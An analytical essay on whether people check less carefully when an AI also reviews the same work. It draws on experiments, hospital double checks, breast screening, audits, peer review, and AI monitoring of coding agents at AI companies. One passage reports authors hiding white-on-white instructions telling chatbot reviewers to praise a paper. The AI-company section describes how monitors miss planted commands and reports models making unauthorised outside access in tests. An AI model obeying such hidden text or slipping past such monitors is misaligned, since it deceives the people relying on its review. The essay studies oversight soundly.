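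*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated battle with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the 60% aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance. Perhaps students followed the less reliable aid too readily unless accountability made them question it, but the errors alone don't show how hard they looked.

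A company can copy the feedback experiments only if it can measure each reviewer's checking, for example with planted defects.

### Better AI, worse AI and bonuses

Several of the models above predict that people work less hard when the AI is good. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications with AI of different quality. The recruiters had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability, which wasn't obvious from the applications. Dell'Acqua's model implies that a better AI can worsen joint results if it makes people inattentive enough.

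In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) quotes a summary of the experiment from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*. According to Mollick, recruiters with the high-quality AI became lazy and careless, and made worse decisions than recruiters with the low-quality one. If a weak AI were especially harmful to effort, one would expect the opposite. But the low-quality AI still gave useful advice, so the experiment can't show what a nearly useless one would do.

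The bonus experiment by Holstein and colleagues measured more directly whether people chose to make an effort. For each distorted image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or went to a separate screen to choose their own. Those paid only for correct answers accepted the AI's answer without trying on 51% of images, compared with 13% for those offered a flat bonus for working independently and 20% for those offered the bonus only where the AI had low confidence.

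People paid only for correct answers relied on the AI less where it was weak. They accepted 73% of its answers on images where AI usually beats people, and 22% on images where people usually do better. They could probably have improved on some of the answers they accepted, but they had five minutes for 30 images, or ten seconds each, so skipping some of the work was sensible.

The bonuses also encouraged some participants to pretend to work independently. With the flat bonus, participants chose to work independently and then gave the AI's answer in 45% of cases, compared with 17% when no bonus was available. Some had reached the same answer themselves, but others said they had only pretended to do the work to collect the money. A company that pays reviewers for an independent verdict could receive the AI's findings reworded, unless it withholds those findings until the reviewer has finished.

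Accuracy changed little. People got 64.3% of images right without a bonus, 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues report very low p-values for these differences, but each is about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is normally too small to distinguish from chance with groups of 60 people. The change in how often people accepted the AI's answer was far larger and more convincing.

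When people make things with an AI instead of checking them, they can do less of one kind of work while producing more. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to create advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The agent could write text, choose images and send messages, but only a person could submit an advertisement.

People working with the AI produced 50% more advertisements per person than people in human pairs, so one person with an AI made about three-quarters as many as two people together. They made 73% fewer direct edits to the text but sent 56% more messages, many of them instructions or suggestions. Because they had moved from writing to directing, a manager who counted only edits would have wrongly concluded that their effort had collapsed.

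Their texts were better and their images worse, and the two kinds of team produced advertisements that performed about equally well on the social network X. Because the experiment contained no known defects to find, it doesn't show whether people scrutinised the AI's work properly. But it shows why a study of reviewers has to measure what they look for as well as how much they type.

### How far effort fell

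None of these experiments gave people an AI that they knew caught only a tenth of defects. The table shows what the main experiments measured and how weak the partner or machine was.

| Experiment | Evidence about effort | Quality of the partner or machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymek and colleagues, chemical plant | Checks recorded by computer | Partner's quality unknown | 59% of reports checked, 78% when alone |
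| *Redundant Automation Monitoring* | Checks and failures found | Partner's quality not varied | 25% fewer failures found, but no loss with expected feedback |
| Cymek, visible marks | Time and area searched | Partner nearly always right | No significant fall compared with working alone |
| Cymek and colleagues, robot | Time and area searched | Robot caught 95% | No fall in either, but 66% of critical defects found instead of 85% |
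| Skitka, flight aid | Inferred from missed events | Aid announced 94% | 59% of unannounced events noticed, 97% without the aid |
| *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* | Inferred from errors | Aid 60% or 80% reliable | More errors with the weaker aid, unless people were accountable |
| Holstein and colleagues | Choice to accept or try | AI worse than people on a third of images | No attempt on 51% of images without a bonus |
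| Ju and Aral | Edits and messages recorded | AI's quality not varied | 73% fewer direct edits, 56% more messages |

Average effort stayed well above zero in every experiment that recorded checks or searching. Effort often fell to zero on individual tasks, as when people accepted an AI's answer without trying the image themselves, but the same people worked on other images, so they had not stopped checking altogether.

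An average can also hide a few people who stop checking altogether. The number of critical defects found varied much more among students working with the robot than among those working alone, so the robot probably reduced some students' counts by far more than the average of one defect.

The most extreme behaviour appeared in Skitka's experiment, where nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six of its wrong instructions, even though accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted them. These students may have stopped checking the instructions entirely, or glanced at the instruments without taking them in. The aid they relied on was right 94% of the time.

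## Double checks in hospitals, auditing, peer review and software

Most of those experiments lasted an hour or two, so they can't show what happens to a second check after people have done it every day for years. Hospitals, accounting firms, academic journals and software projects have used second checks for much longer. Their records are harder to interpret, because people usually have a reason for choosing which work gets a second check.

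### Medicines that two nurses check

In many hospitals, two nurses must verify a dose before one of them gives it to the patient. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces the practice to American hospitals in the 1960s. The hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineers without testing whether it reduced errors.

In an independent check, each nurse works out the dose and compares the medicine with the patient's chart without hearing the other's answer, similar to the blind double check described earlier. In a primed check, the first nurse states the medicine and dose, and the second decides whether she agrees, much as a human reviewer does when the AI reports first.

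*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking lowers the error rate. Only three were of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third recorded only how often nurses double-checked as required.

In 2016, Westbrook and her colleagues observed 298 nurses in an Australian children's hospital as they gave more than 5,100 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70% of the doses. Westbrook reports that the nurses worked independently in only 1% of cases and shared information in 93%.

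When the policy required a double check, errors were about as common with one (72 per 100 doses) as without one (71 per 100). These rates are high because they include departures from hospital procedure as well as wrong drugs and doses. The comparison is imprecise because nurses skipped or cut short only 231 of the 3,563 required checks. After adjustment for differences between nurses and patients, the result is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase.

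For the remaining doses, nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check, and they asked about a quarter of the time. Errors were less common with a second check (29 per 100 doses) than without one (37 per 100). A nurse who asks for a check presumably wants her colleague to do it properly. But she may also be taking more care with that dose herself, which would lower the error rate whatever her colleague did.

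The observers couldn't tell whether nurses prepared doses less carefully because a colleague would check them. To find out, Westbrook's team ran a randomised trial with 82 nurses in simulated wards. Pairs of nurses gave medicines that contained planted errors. Sometimes one nurse checked alone, and sometimes the pair did an independent double check.

The table compares the results with two predictions. One assumes that each nurse in a pair finds as many errors as she would alone and that their misses are unrelated. The other comes from the earlier model of two identical free-riding reviewers with a quadratic cost of effort.

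| Experience | Errors found by one nurse | Errors found by two | Prediction if neither relaxes | Prediction if both free-ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66% | 78% | 89% | 64% |
| Under five years | 73% | 67% | 93% | 67% |
| Five years or more | 63% | 83% | 86% | 62% |

Experienced nurses got nearly the full benefit of a second check. Less experienced nurses did no better in pairs than alone, as the free-riding model predicts. They found 26% more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair. This is good evidence that some people check less carefully when they know a colleague will check after them, although the estimate for less experienced pairs is uncertain (57% to 75%).

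Free-riding may not be the whole explanation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, cite evidence that junior nurses are reluctant to challenge senior ones. Two nurses may also miss the same error because it is hard to spot. The nurses told Westbrook's team that independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward, so even the experienced nurses' result may be hard to reproduce there.

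A second nurse can also check a step and miss the mistake in it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, and in 14 cases the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong.

A nurse who finds two-thirds of planted errors on her own is not a weak checker, so the closest evidence on weak partners comes from interviews. Zhao and colleagues reviewed a group discussion in which Australian nurses said they were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in their colleagues. But nurses in New Zealand were less likely to double-check if they couldn't find an approachable and trustworthy colleague. People may respond to a poor checker by taking more care or by not consulting them. A reviewer who ignores a weak AI does no harm as long as she keeps doing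 her own check.

Software seems to discourage double-checking in some cases and help it in others. At the Australian hospital, nurses were less likely to complete a required double check when they used an electronic medication chart instead of a paper one. They may have relied on the software, or sharing a screen may have been awkward. Dutch nurses, however, said that electronic records and barcode scanners helped because they completed five of the check's seven steps and saved time.

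An American children's intensive care unit stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Westbrook reports no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths among the 4,417 children treated over 40 months. The second check may have added little, or nurses may have prepared doses more carefully once they knew nobody would check their work. Other safety improvements could also have hidden a small increase in errors.

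### Breast screening with a strong AI

The AI systems used in breast screening are much better than a weak AI reviewer. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one widely tested system correctly classifies most of the cancers that screening finds. It also identifies about half of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round.

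*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women in MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammogram reading. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists based on its estimate of the risk, and marked suspicious areas for them.

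| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (calculated from the figures below) | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Adding an AI therefore doesn't have to lower the system's detection rate, even if people do much less of the checking.

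The university's announcement is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases", which overstates the evidence. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial shows that the AI-supported system was not much worse on this measure and may have been better. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred. The next screening might have found some of the additional cancers anyway, and others might have grown too slowly to cause harm.

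The trial compared two complete systems, so it can't show whether individual radiologists looked less carefully. If they did, the AI's help made up for it. Most of the reduction in reading came from a deliberate choice to use one reader instead of two, so it isn't a sign of free-riding. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* makes the same point, that whoever sets the AI's threshold decides how much work it saves.

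The German PRAIM study provides more evidence about attention. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 460,000 women whose mammograms were each read by two radiologists. The AI labelled more than half of the scans "normal" before the radiologists opened them. If a radiologist using the AI software judged a scan unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" feature showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

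Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans the AI labelled normal and 30 seconds on those it left unlabelled. Some of this difference would exist without AI, because normal scans are easier to read. The software couldn't record reading times in the comparison group, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from radiologists paying less attention.

The cancers that the AI mislabelled as normal are more informative. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans labelled normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the comparison group, where neither radiologist used the AI software for the report, they found 25 among 107,164 scans that the AI would have labelled normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. If the whole difference came from less careful reading, radiologists missed about 16 cancers because of the label, compared with 204 diagnosed because of the safety net.

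These numbers are small, and the two groups of scans may have differed because radiologists could choose whether to use the software for each scan, sometimes after seeing the AI's label. Radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of these scans to a meeting for discussion, which suggests that those using the AI were still looking for problems. After adjusting for which radiologists used the AI and which scans they used it on, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it.

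A system can also hide the AI's result from the radiologists entirely. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which an AI acted as a third reader and the two radiologists couldn't see its scores. The three readers together did better than the usual two.

England began a larger trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If the researchers record reading times with and without AI, they could measure AI's effect on effort more directly than MASAI and PRAIM did.

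### A big auditor with a small partner

A small accounting firm that shares an audit with a big one may be the closest human parallel to a weak AI reviewer. In a joint audit, two firms divide the work and sign one opinion on a company's accounts. Deng, Lu, Simunic and Ye (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, modelled how much evidence each firm would gather and showed that pairing a big firm with a small one can produce less precise evidence than an audit by one firm, because the two firms free-ride on each other.

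An example based on Varian's additive case shows how this can happen. Suppose each unit of work halves the share of accounting errors that remain. A big firm working alone would bear the whole cost of any lawsuit over a missed error, so it does three units and finds 87.5% of errors. If a small firm joins and accepts 30% of the liability, the big firm bears only 70% of the cost and stops after about two and a half units. The small firm's share would justify only about one and a quarter units if it worked alone. The big firm already does more than that, so the small firm does nothing, and the share of errors found falls to 82%.

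The small firm does harm here by taking on part of the liability, which shrinks the big firm's stake. An AI reviewer can't be sued, so adding one doesn't change the human reviewer's stake unless people start treating her differently. If managers began to excuse missed defects because the AI had missed them too, her stake would also shrink.

France requires joint audits for many companies. Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009), in *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement*, looked for unusual accounting adjustments that increase reported profits. Companies that paired one of the four largest audit firms with a smaller one were less likely to make such adjustments than companies with two smaller auditors, and companies with two of the largest were even less likely to. The quality of both auditors therefore seems to matter. But companies choose their auditors, and those with nothing to hide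 may prefer stricter ones. The study also doesn't show what a large firm would have done alone.

Denmark stopped requiring joint audits in 2005, which allows a more direct comparison. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017), in *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit*, found no clear difference in unusual adjustments to profits between joint and single audits. This would be expected if the second auditor had added little. However, new international accounting rules took effect in the European Union the same year, and such adjustments are only an indirect measure of how well anyone checked.

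Zerni and colleagues (2012) found signs of better audits among Swedish companies that voluntarily hired two auditors. Like the nurses who chose to ask for a second check, those companies may have been more careful to begin with. All three studies rely on companies' published accounts and don't measure how hard either auditor worked, so they are weak tests of free-riding.

### Referees and chatbots

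Academic journals usually have two or three researchers, called referees, review each paper anonymously. *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (Chetty, Saez and Sándor, 2014) reports an experiment on what makes referees respond, run with 1,500 of them at the *Journal of Public Economics*.

Researchers randomly assigned a journal's referees to four groups. One had six weeks to write a report and another had four. A third was offered $100 for meeting the four-week deadline, and the journal told the fourth that it would publish how long each referee took.

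The shorter deadline reduced the median review time by about 12 days, and paying referees reduced it by roughly another eight. Publicity had a smaller effect, but it worked especially well on tenured professors, who responded less to deadlines and cash. After the payments stopped, the referees who had received them were no slower than those who had only had the shorter deadline, so there was no sign that money had weakened their other motives.

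None of the policies made much difference to the quality of the reports. They rewarded speed, and the journal got faster reports. The experiment predates chatbots that can write a plausible report in seconds. Today the same $100 might also reward referees who hand the job to an AI, as in Hakobyan's model, where reports only need to look diligent.

Many reviewers do seem to use AI in this way. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang and colleagues (2024) estimated that chatbots had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews from several AI conferences. By late 2025 the practice had spread. In *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*, Naddaf (2025) reported that a detection company classed about 21% of the reviews for one large conference as entirely AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and they can't tell whether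 a reviewer read the paper before asking a chatbot to write up her opinion.

Liang and colleagues also found more AI text in reviews submitted close to the deadline, and among reviewers who were less likely to reply to the authors' responses. This fits the idea that people use AI to avoid effort, but it doesn't show that AI made anyone less engaged, because the comparison is between different reviewers. A busy or uninterested reviewer might have written a hurried report and ignored the authors even without a chatbot.

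Bruno, a professor of radiology, describes how some authors now hide instructions in a manuscript, in white text on a white background, telling a chatbot to make only positive comments. Others consider this misconduct, but he calls it "a sting operation" that affects only reviewers who aren't doing their job. The hidden text resembles a planted defect, except that the authors benefit when a chatbot obeys it. A conference could instead plant a harmless instruction, such as a request to include an odd phrase, to identify reports that a chatbot wrote.

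An AI can also make reviewers do more. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment with more than 20,000 reviews at the same annual conference. Reviewers first wrote their own reports. An AI then pointed out vague comments, possible misunderstandings and rude remarks in some of the reports, and the reviewers could choose whether to revise them.

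About 27% of reviewers who received AI feedback on their reports revised them. The feedback also led to longer reports and longer discussions between reviewers and authors. Longer reports aren't always better, but these reviewers clearly hadn't stopped working. The AI in this experiment commented on the reports and didn't assess the papers, so reviewers had little AI work to free-ride on.

### Code review before and after a bot

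Software projects record in detail who commented on a change and who approved it. *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (Wessel et al., 2020) uses such records from 1,194 open-source projects to compare activity before and after each project adopted a review bot. The bots were older and simpler than today's AI reviewers. Many did narrow jobs, such as reporting how much of the code the automatic tests covered, so they would have been very weak at finding a fault like the one in the safety filter.

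After adopting the bots, projects accepted more changes each month and rejected fewer, and their developers communicated less. Reviewers may have begun to approve changes with less scrutiny, or developers may have fixed simple problems as soon as the bot reported them, leaving less to discuss. The study looked for a sudden shift at the moment of adoption, which helps rule out gradual trends. But a project may tighten other rules when it installs a bot, and the records don't show how many defects got through.

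Cihan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, studied a modern AI reviewer at the appliance maker Beko. They examined 4,335 changes, of which the AI reviewed 1,568. Developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved, so they treated it as at least somewhat useful, but this figure doesn't measure what share of all defects the AI caught.

The average time to close a change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. This increase isn't evidence that people read more carefully, even though leaving reviews to the AI might be expected to make approvals faster. The longer time includes fixing what the AI found and waiting for someone to return to the change, and the changes may have differed in size or difficulty.

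## AI reviewers at technology companies: reports and measurement

Anthropic and OpenAI use AI to check code, commands, test transcripts and suspicious activity on their own systems. Both publish figures on how much their AI reviewers catch. They publish much less about the people who still check the same work, although Anthropic has run one large experiment on human reviewers working without an AI.

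### Where a person still has to approve

At Anthropic, several AI agents review every change to the company's code, each looking for a narrow kind of problem. Clinton explains in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company reserves human review for regulated or critical code. For other code, Anthropic's AI model Claude can approve and merge a change. People later check a sample of these approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. The agents start work when an engineer submits a change, so a human reviewer normally works in the AI-first arrangement.

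OpenAI also has an AI review every change. According to ZenML's *deploying agentic code review at scale with gpt 5 codex*, many of its engineers run the AI review before they submit their code. A colleague who then reviews the change doesn't see the defects that the AI found and the engineer fixed, so she may find less to correct even if she reads as carefully as before.

Coding agents, which write and run code for a user, have traditionally asked permission before running a risky command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an AI now decides these requests by default for users on individual and team plans. The agent may still ask the user about a blocked action, and the system returns to manual approval if the AI blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

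OpenAI's equivalent leaves even less to the user. In an illustrative example from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions went to the AI reviewer. It denied seven, and only three of those reached a person. According to OpenAI's documentation, the coding agent receives the reasons for a denial and can then look for a safer route.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes an AI supervisor that looks for suspicious activity in at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that the company's coding agent produces for most employees. The edits and commands go ahead without waiting for approval. The supervisor flags about 10,000 cases a week. A second AI discards common false alarms, and a third step summarises the rest. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, so AI selects almost everything the researcher sees.

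People make the final decision in some other cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that some high-risk training environments will stay paused until people have reviewed them.

### What the companies publish

The table covers the documents above and Anthropic's earlier post about its code reviewer.

| Use of AI | Human review time | How often people overrule the AI | Missed defects |
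|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, code | Not given | Engineers marked under 1% of findings incorrect | AI would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents |
| Anthropic, commands | Not given | Not given | AI missed 11% of planted commands, people working alone missed 86% |
| Anthropic, suspicious activity | Not given | Not given | AI supervisor missed 0% to 9% in tests, with no figure for the second AI or the researcher |
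| OpenAI, commands | Not given | Tracked, but no rate given | AI missed about 1% to 10% of synthetic cases |

None of these figures measures the catch rate of people working alongside an AI. The closest figure from Anthropic's code review is Clinton's estimate that the current AI reviewers would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. Because those bugs had already got past the earlier checks, the estimate measures what the AI adds if people keep checking as before. It leaves out any bugs that people used to catch and would now miss.

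Clinton also describes how Anthropic tests a new AI reviewer. The AI starts by posting comments for people to approve, and the security team tries to slip malicious changes past it. The company could give its human reviewers the same planted-defect test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports one clear miss by an AI checking test transcripts. The company used AI to search for tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. The search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, which staff discovered while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. In a much wider scan, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

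### A thousand people and one dangerous command

Anthropic's test of command approvals provides its most useful evidence on human effort. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

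The published counts also show that people had refused six of the 116 commands this AI let through, so adding a person would have caught about 5% of the AI's misses. If the human and AI misses had been unrelated, people would have refused about 16. People and the AI evidently tended to miss the same commands, so the formula for independent checks overstates their combined catch rate, giving 90.5% when the actual rate is 89.6%.

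If people stopped reading these commands, the combined rate would fall only from 89.6% to 89.0%. An AI would need to catch only 14% to match reviewers this inattentive, so even a mediocre one could replace them. But if a very weak AI caught 5% and people then stopped reading, detection would fall by almost two-thirds.

The testers may have cared less than people working on their own projects, since the study took place in a test environment. Real users approve 97% of requests to run commands but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. OpenAI's AI reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and the company treats this as a sign that the system is usable.

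### What outsiders can see

Outside evaluators have had limited means of checking how well this monitoring works. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August 2026 report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and the conclusions didn't change.

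Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that the company withheld from the public report. But even METR was reading the company's account of its monitoring, which is poor evidence of how carefully a researcher reads 20 transcripts.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) later announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The October review was done without such access. The public may still see little of what such a team learns. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the speed of research and not monitoring, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

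### One team's loss of attention

A story from June 2026 comes closer to the claim about weak AI reviewers. After an AI began reviewing a team's commands, the team reportedly paid less attention to them. The story's first-hand source is uncertain. AI tools for reviewing commands existed by May, when *We're using LLMs to classify risk before execution in prod* (andriosr, 2026) introduced one that allows a command, blocks it or sends it to a person, but nothing connects that product with the team.

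Even if the story is accurate, it is a single case without a comparison team, and the loss of attention could have other causes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention after approving many requests, with no AI reviewer involved. In the test with 1,053 people, the share who refused the dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each person saw only one such command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

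Human review may also be weaker when harmful commands are rare. In the February risk report, Anthropic called its employees' review of commands weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. It thought the likely reason was that employees were less cautious because almost none of the commands they reviewed were malicious.

The team in the June story may have been tired, bored or sensibly relying on a good AI. To show that a weak AI had reduced their effort, someone would need to know what share of dangerous commands the team caught before and after it started using the AI, how many the AI caught, and how a similar team without an AI reviewer did over the same period.

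### Why approval time misleads

Companies can easily record how long a reviewer takes to approve a change, but that time doesn't reliably show how carefully she reviewed it. If an AI explains unfamiliar code well, a reviewer may find the same defects in half an hour that used to take her an hour. Another reviewer may open a change, go to lunch and approve it unread two hours later.

Longer reviews can also accompany worse results. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros, which sells tools for measuring software teams. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median review took 441.5% longer, but incidents per change rose by 242.7% and the number of changes merged without any review by 31.3%. As at Beko, the extra time may reflect harder code or longer waits. Equal times can also mislead, as they did in the robot experiment.

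Approval time is still useful as a warning, although a normal time doesn't show that the reviewer read the code. A reviewer who approves 400 changed lines in 20 seconds hasn't read them.

### An experiment with planted defects

A company can measure effort more directly by planting known defects in the review queue and removing them before release. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports similar advice to occasionally put errors into AI output, track whether reviewers catch them, and share the results anonymously with the team. This would show how much reviewers miss, but the company also needs a comparison group to learn whether the AI is the cause.

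A company could randomly assign reviewers to work without AI, to see the AI's report first, or to give their own verdict before seeing it. Comparing the human-first group with the group without AI would show the effect of knowing that another check exists. Comparing the human-first group with the AI-first group would show the effect of seeing the report before giving a verdict. Each person should stay in one group for several weeks, because habits may carry over between arrangements.

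Some reviewers should have a strong AI and others a weak one. If the strong AI catches 80% of defects, the company can create a weak one with a 10% catch rate by showing only one in eight of the strong AI's correct findings, chosen at random. The reports would be equally well written, so only the catch rate would differ. Someone outside the experiment would need to handle the withheld findings on real defects before release. The company should tell reviewers their AI's catch rate, and could leave another group uninformed to measure overtrust.

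AI reviewers can have low catch rates in practice. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four AI reviewers on 146 changes. They flagged 617 places in the code, and 93.4% of those places were each flagged by only one reviewer. On average, each AI flagged just over a quarter of the places. If most of the findings were genuine, each AI missed, on average, nearly three-quarters of the problems the four found together. But two of the same products caught 44% and 82% of bugs in one benchmark, so a company should measure the catch rate q on its own code.

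The experiment could also vary individual responsibility. Half the reviewers would know that their manager will see their individual catch rates, and the other half that the company will report only a team total. If the AI reduces effort mainly through free-riding, it should do so less among reviewers whose manager sees their individual results. Both conditions also need groups without AI, because people may work harder when a manager can see their results. Together, these comparisons would help separate the four causes of reduced checking set out earlier.

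The company must count only planted defects that the AI didn't flag, because a reviewer can "catch" a flagged defect by agreeing with the AI. To compare groups fairly, the company should run the AI on the same defects in every group and hide its findings where necessary.

### How many defects it would take

The sample size depends mostly on how large a fall the company wants to be able to detect. Suppose reviewers catch a share p₁ of planted defects without AI and p₂ with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

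n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

scored defects. For a fall from 80% to 70%, this is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290. The last column of the table assumes that the company plants a defect in one change in twenty and that the AI flags none of them.

| Human catch rate falls from 80% to | Scored defects per group | Changes reviewed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 1,680 | 33,600 |
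| 72% | 440 | 8,800 |
| 70% | 290 | 5,800 |
| 60% | 80 | 1,600 |
| 0% | 7 | 140 |

The last row uses an exact test because the formula is unreliable for such an extreme difference. The first two rows show the falls that the independent-checks model predicted for an AI that catches 5% of defects and one that catches 10%. Only a large company could test the first prediction, but almost any company could test for a collapse to zero.

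Collapse is therefore the easiest prediction to refute, and a company could test it within days. If reviewers with a weak AI still caught 76% of defects, the chance that they would miss seven in a row would be about one in 22,000.

The figures assume each result is independent. Some people are better reviewers than others, so the company learns less from giving five defects to one person than from giving them to five different people. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.1 and each person receives five defects, the company needs 40% more defects, or about 410 per group instead of 290.

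A strong AI also makes the experiment larger. If it flags 80% of planted defects, only the 20% it misses can be scored, so the company has to plant 1,450 to score 290. A full design with two AI strengths, two orders of review, a group without AI, and named and anonymous versions of each has ten groups. Detecting a ten-point fall between any two of them would take 2,900 scored defects. A company could start with two groups, one without AI and one with a weak AI that reports first, which would need 580 scored defects.

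Anthropic's test of command approvals was large enough to include a simple test of free-riding. People refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and detecting a drop to half that rate takes about 310 people per group. Anthropic could have shown an AI's verdict to half of its 1,053 testers before they decided, with more than 500 people in each group.

The company should also look at individual results. Suppose the average catch rate falls from 80% to 76%. Everyone may have relaxed slightly, or one reviewer in twenty may have stopped checking. If 336 reviewers are each given five of 1,680 defects, the second explanation implies that about 17 of them would catch nothing. If every reviewer instead had a 76% chance of catching each defect, probably no one would miss all five. Some reviewers may catch nothing even without an AI, so the company should compare this number with the number in the group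 that worked alone.
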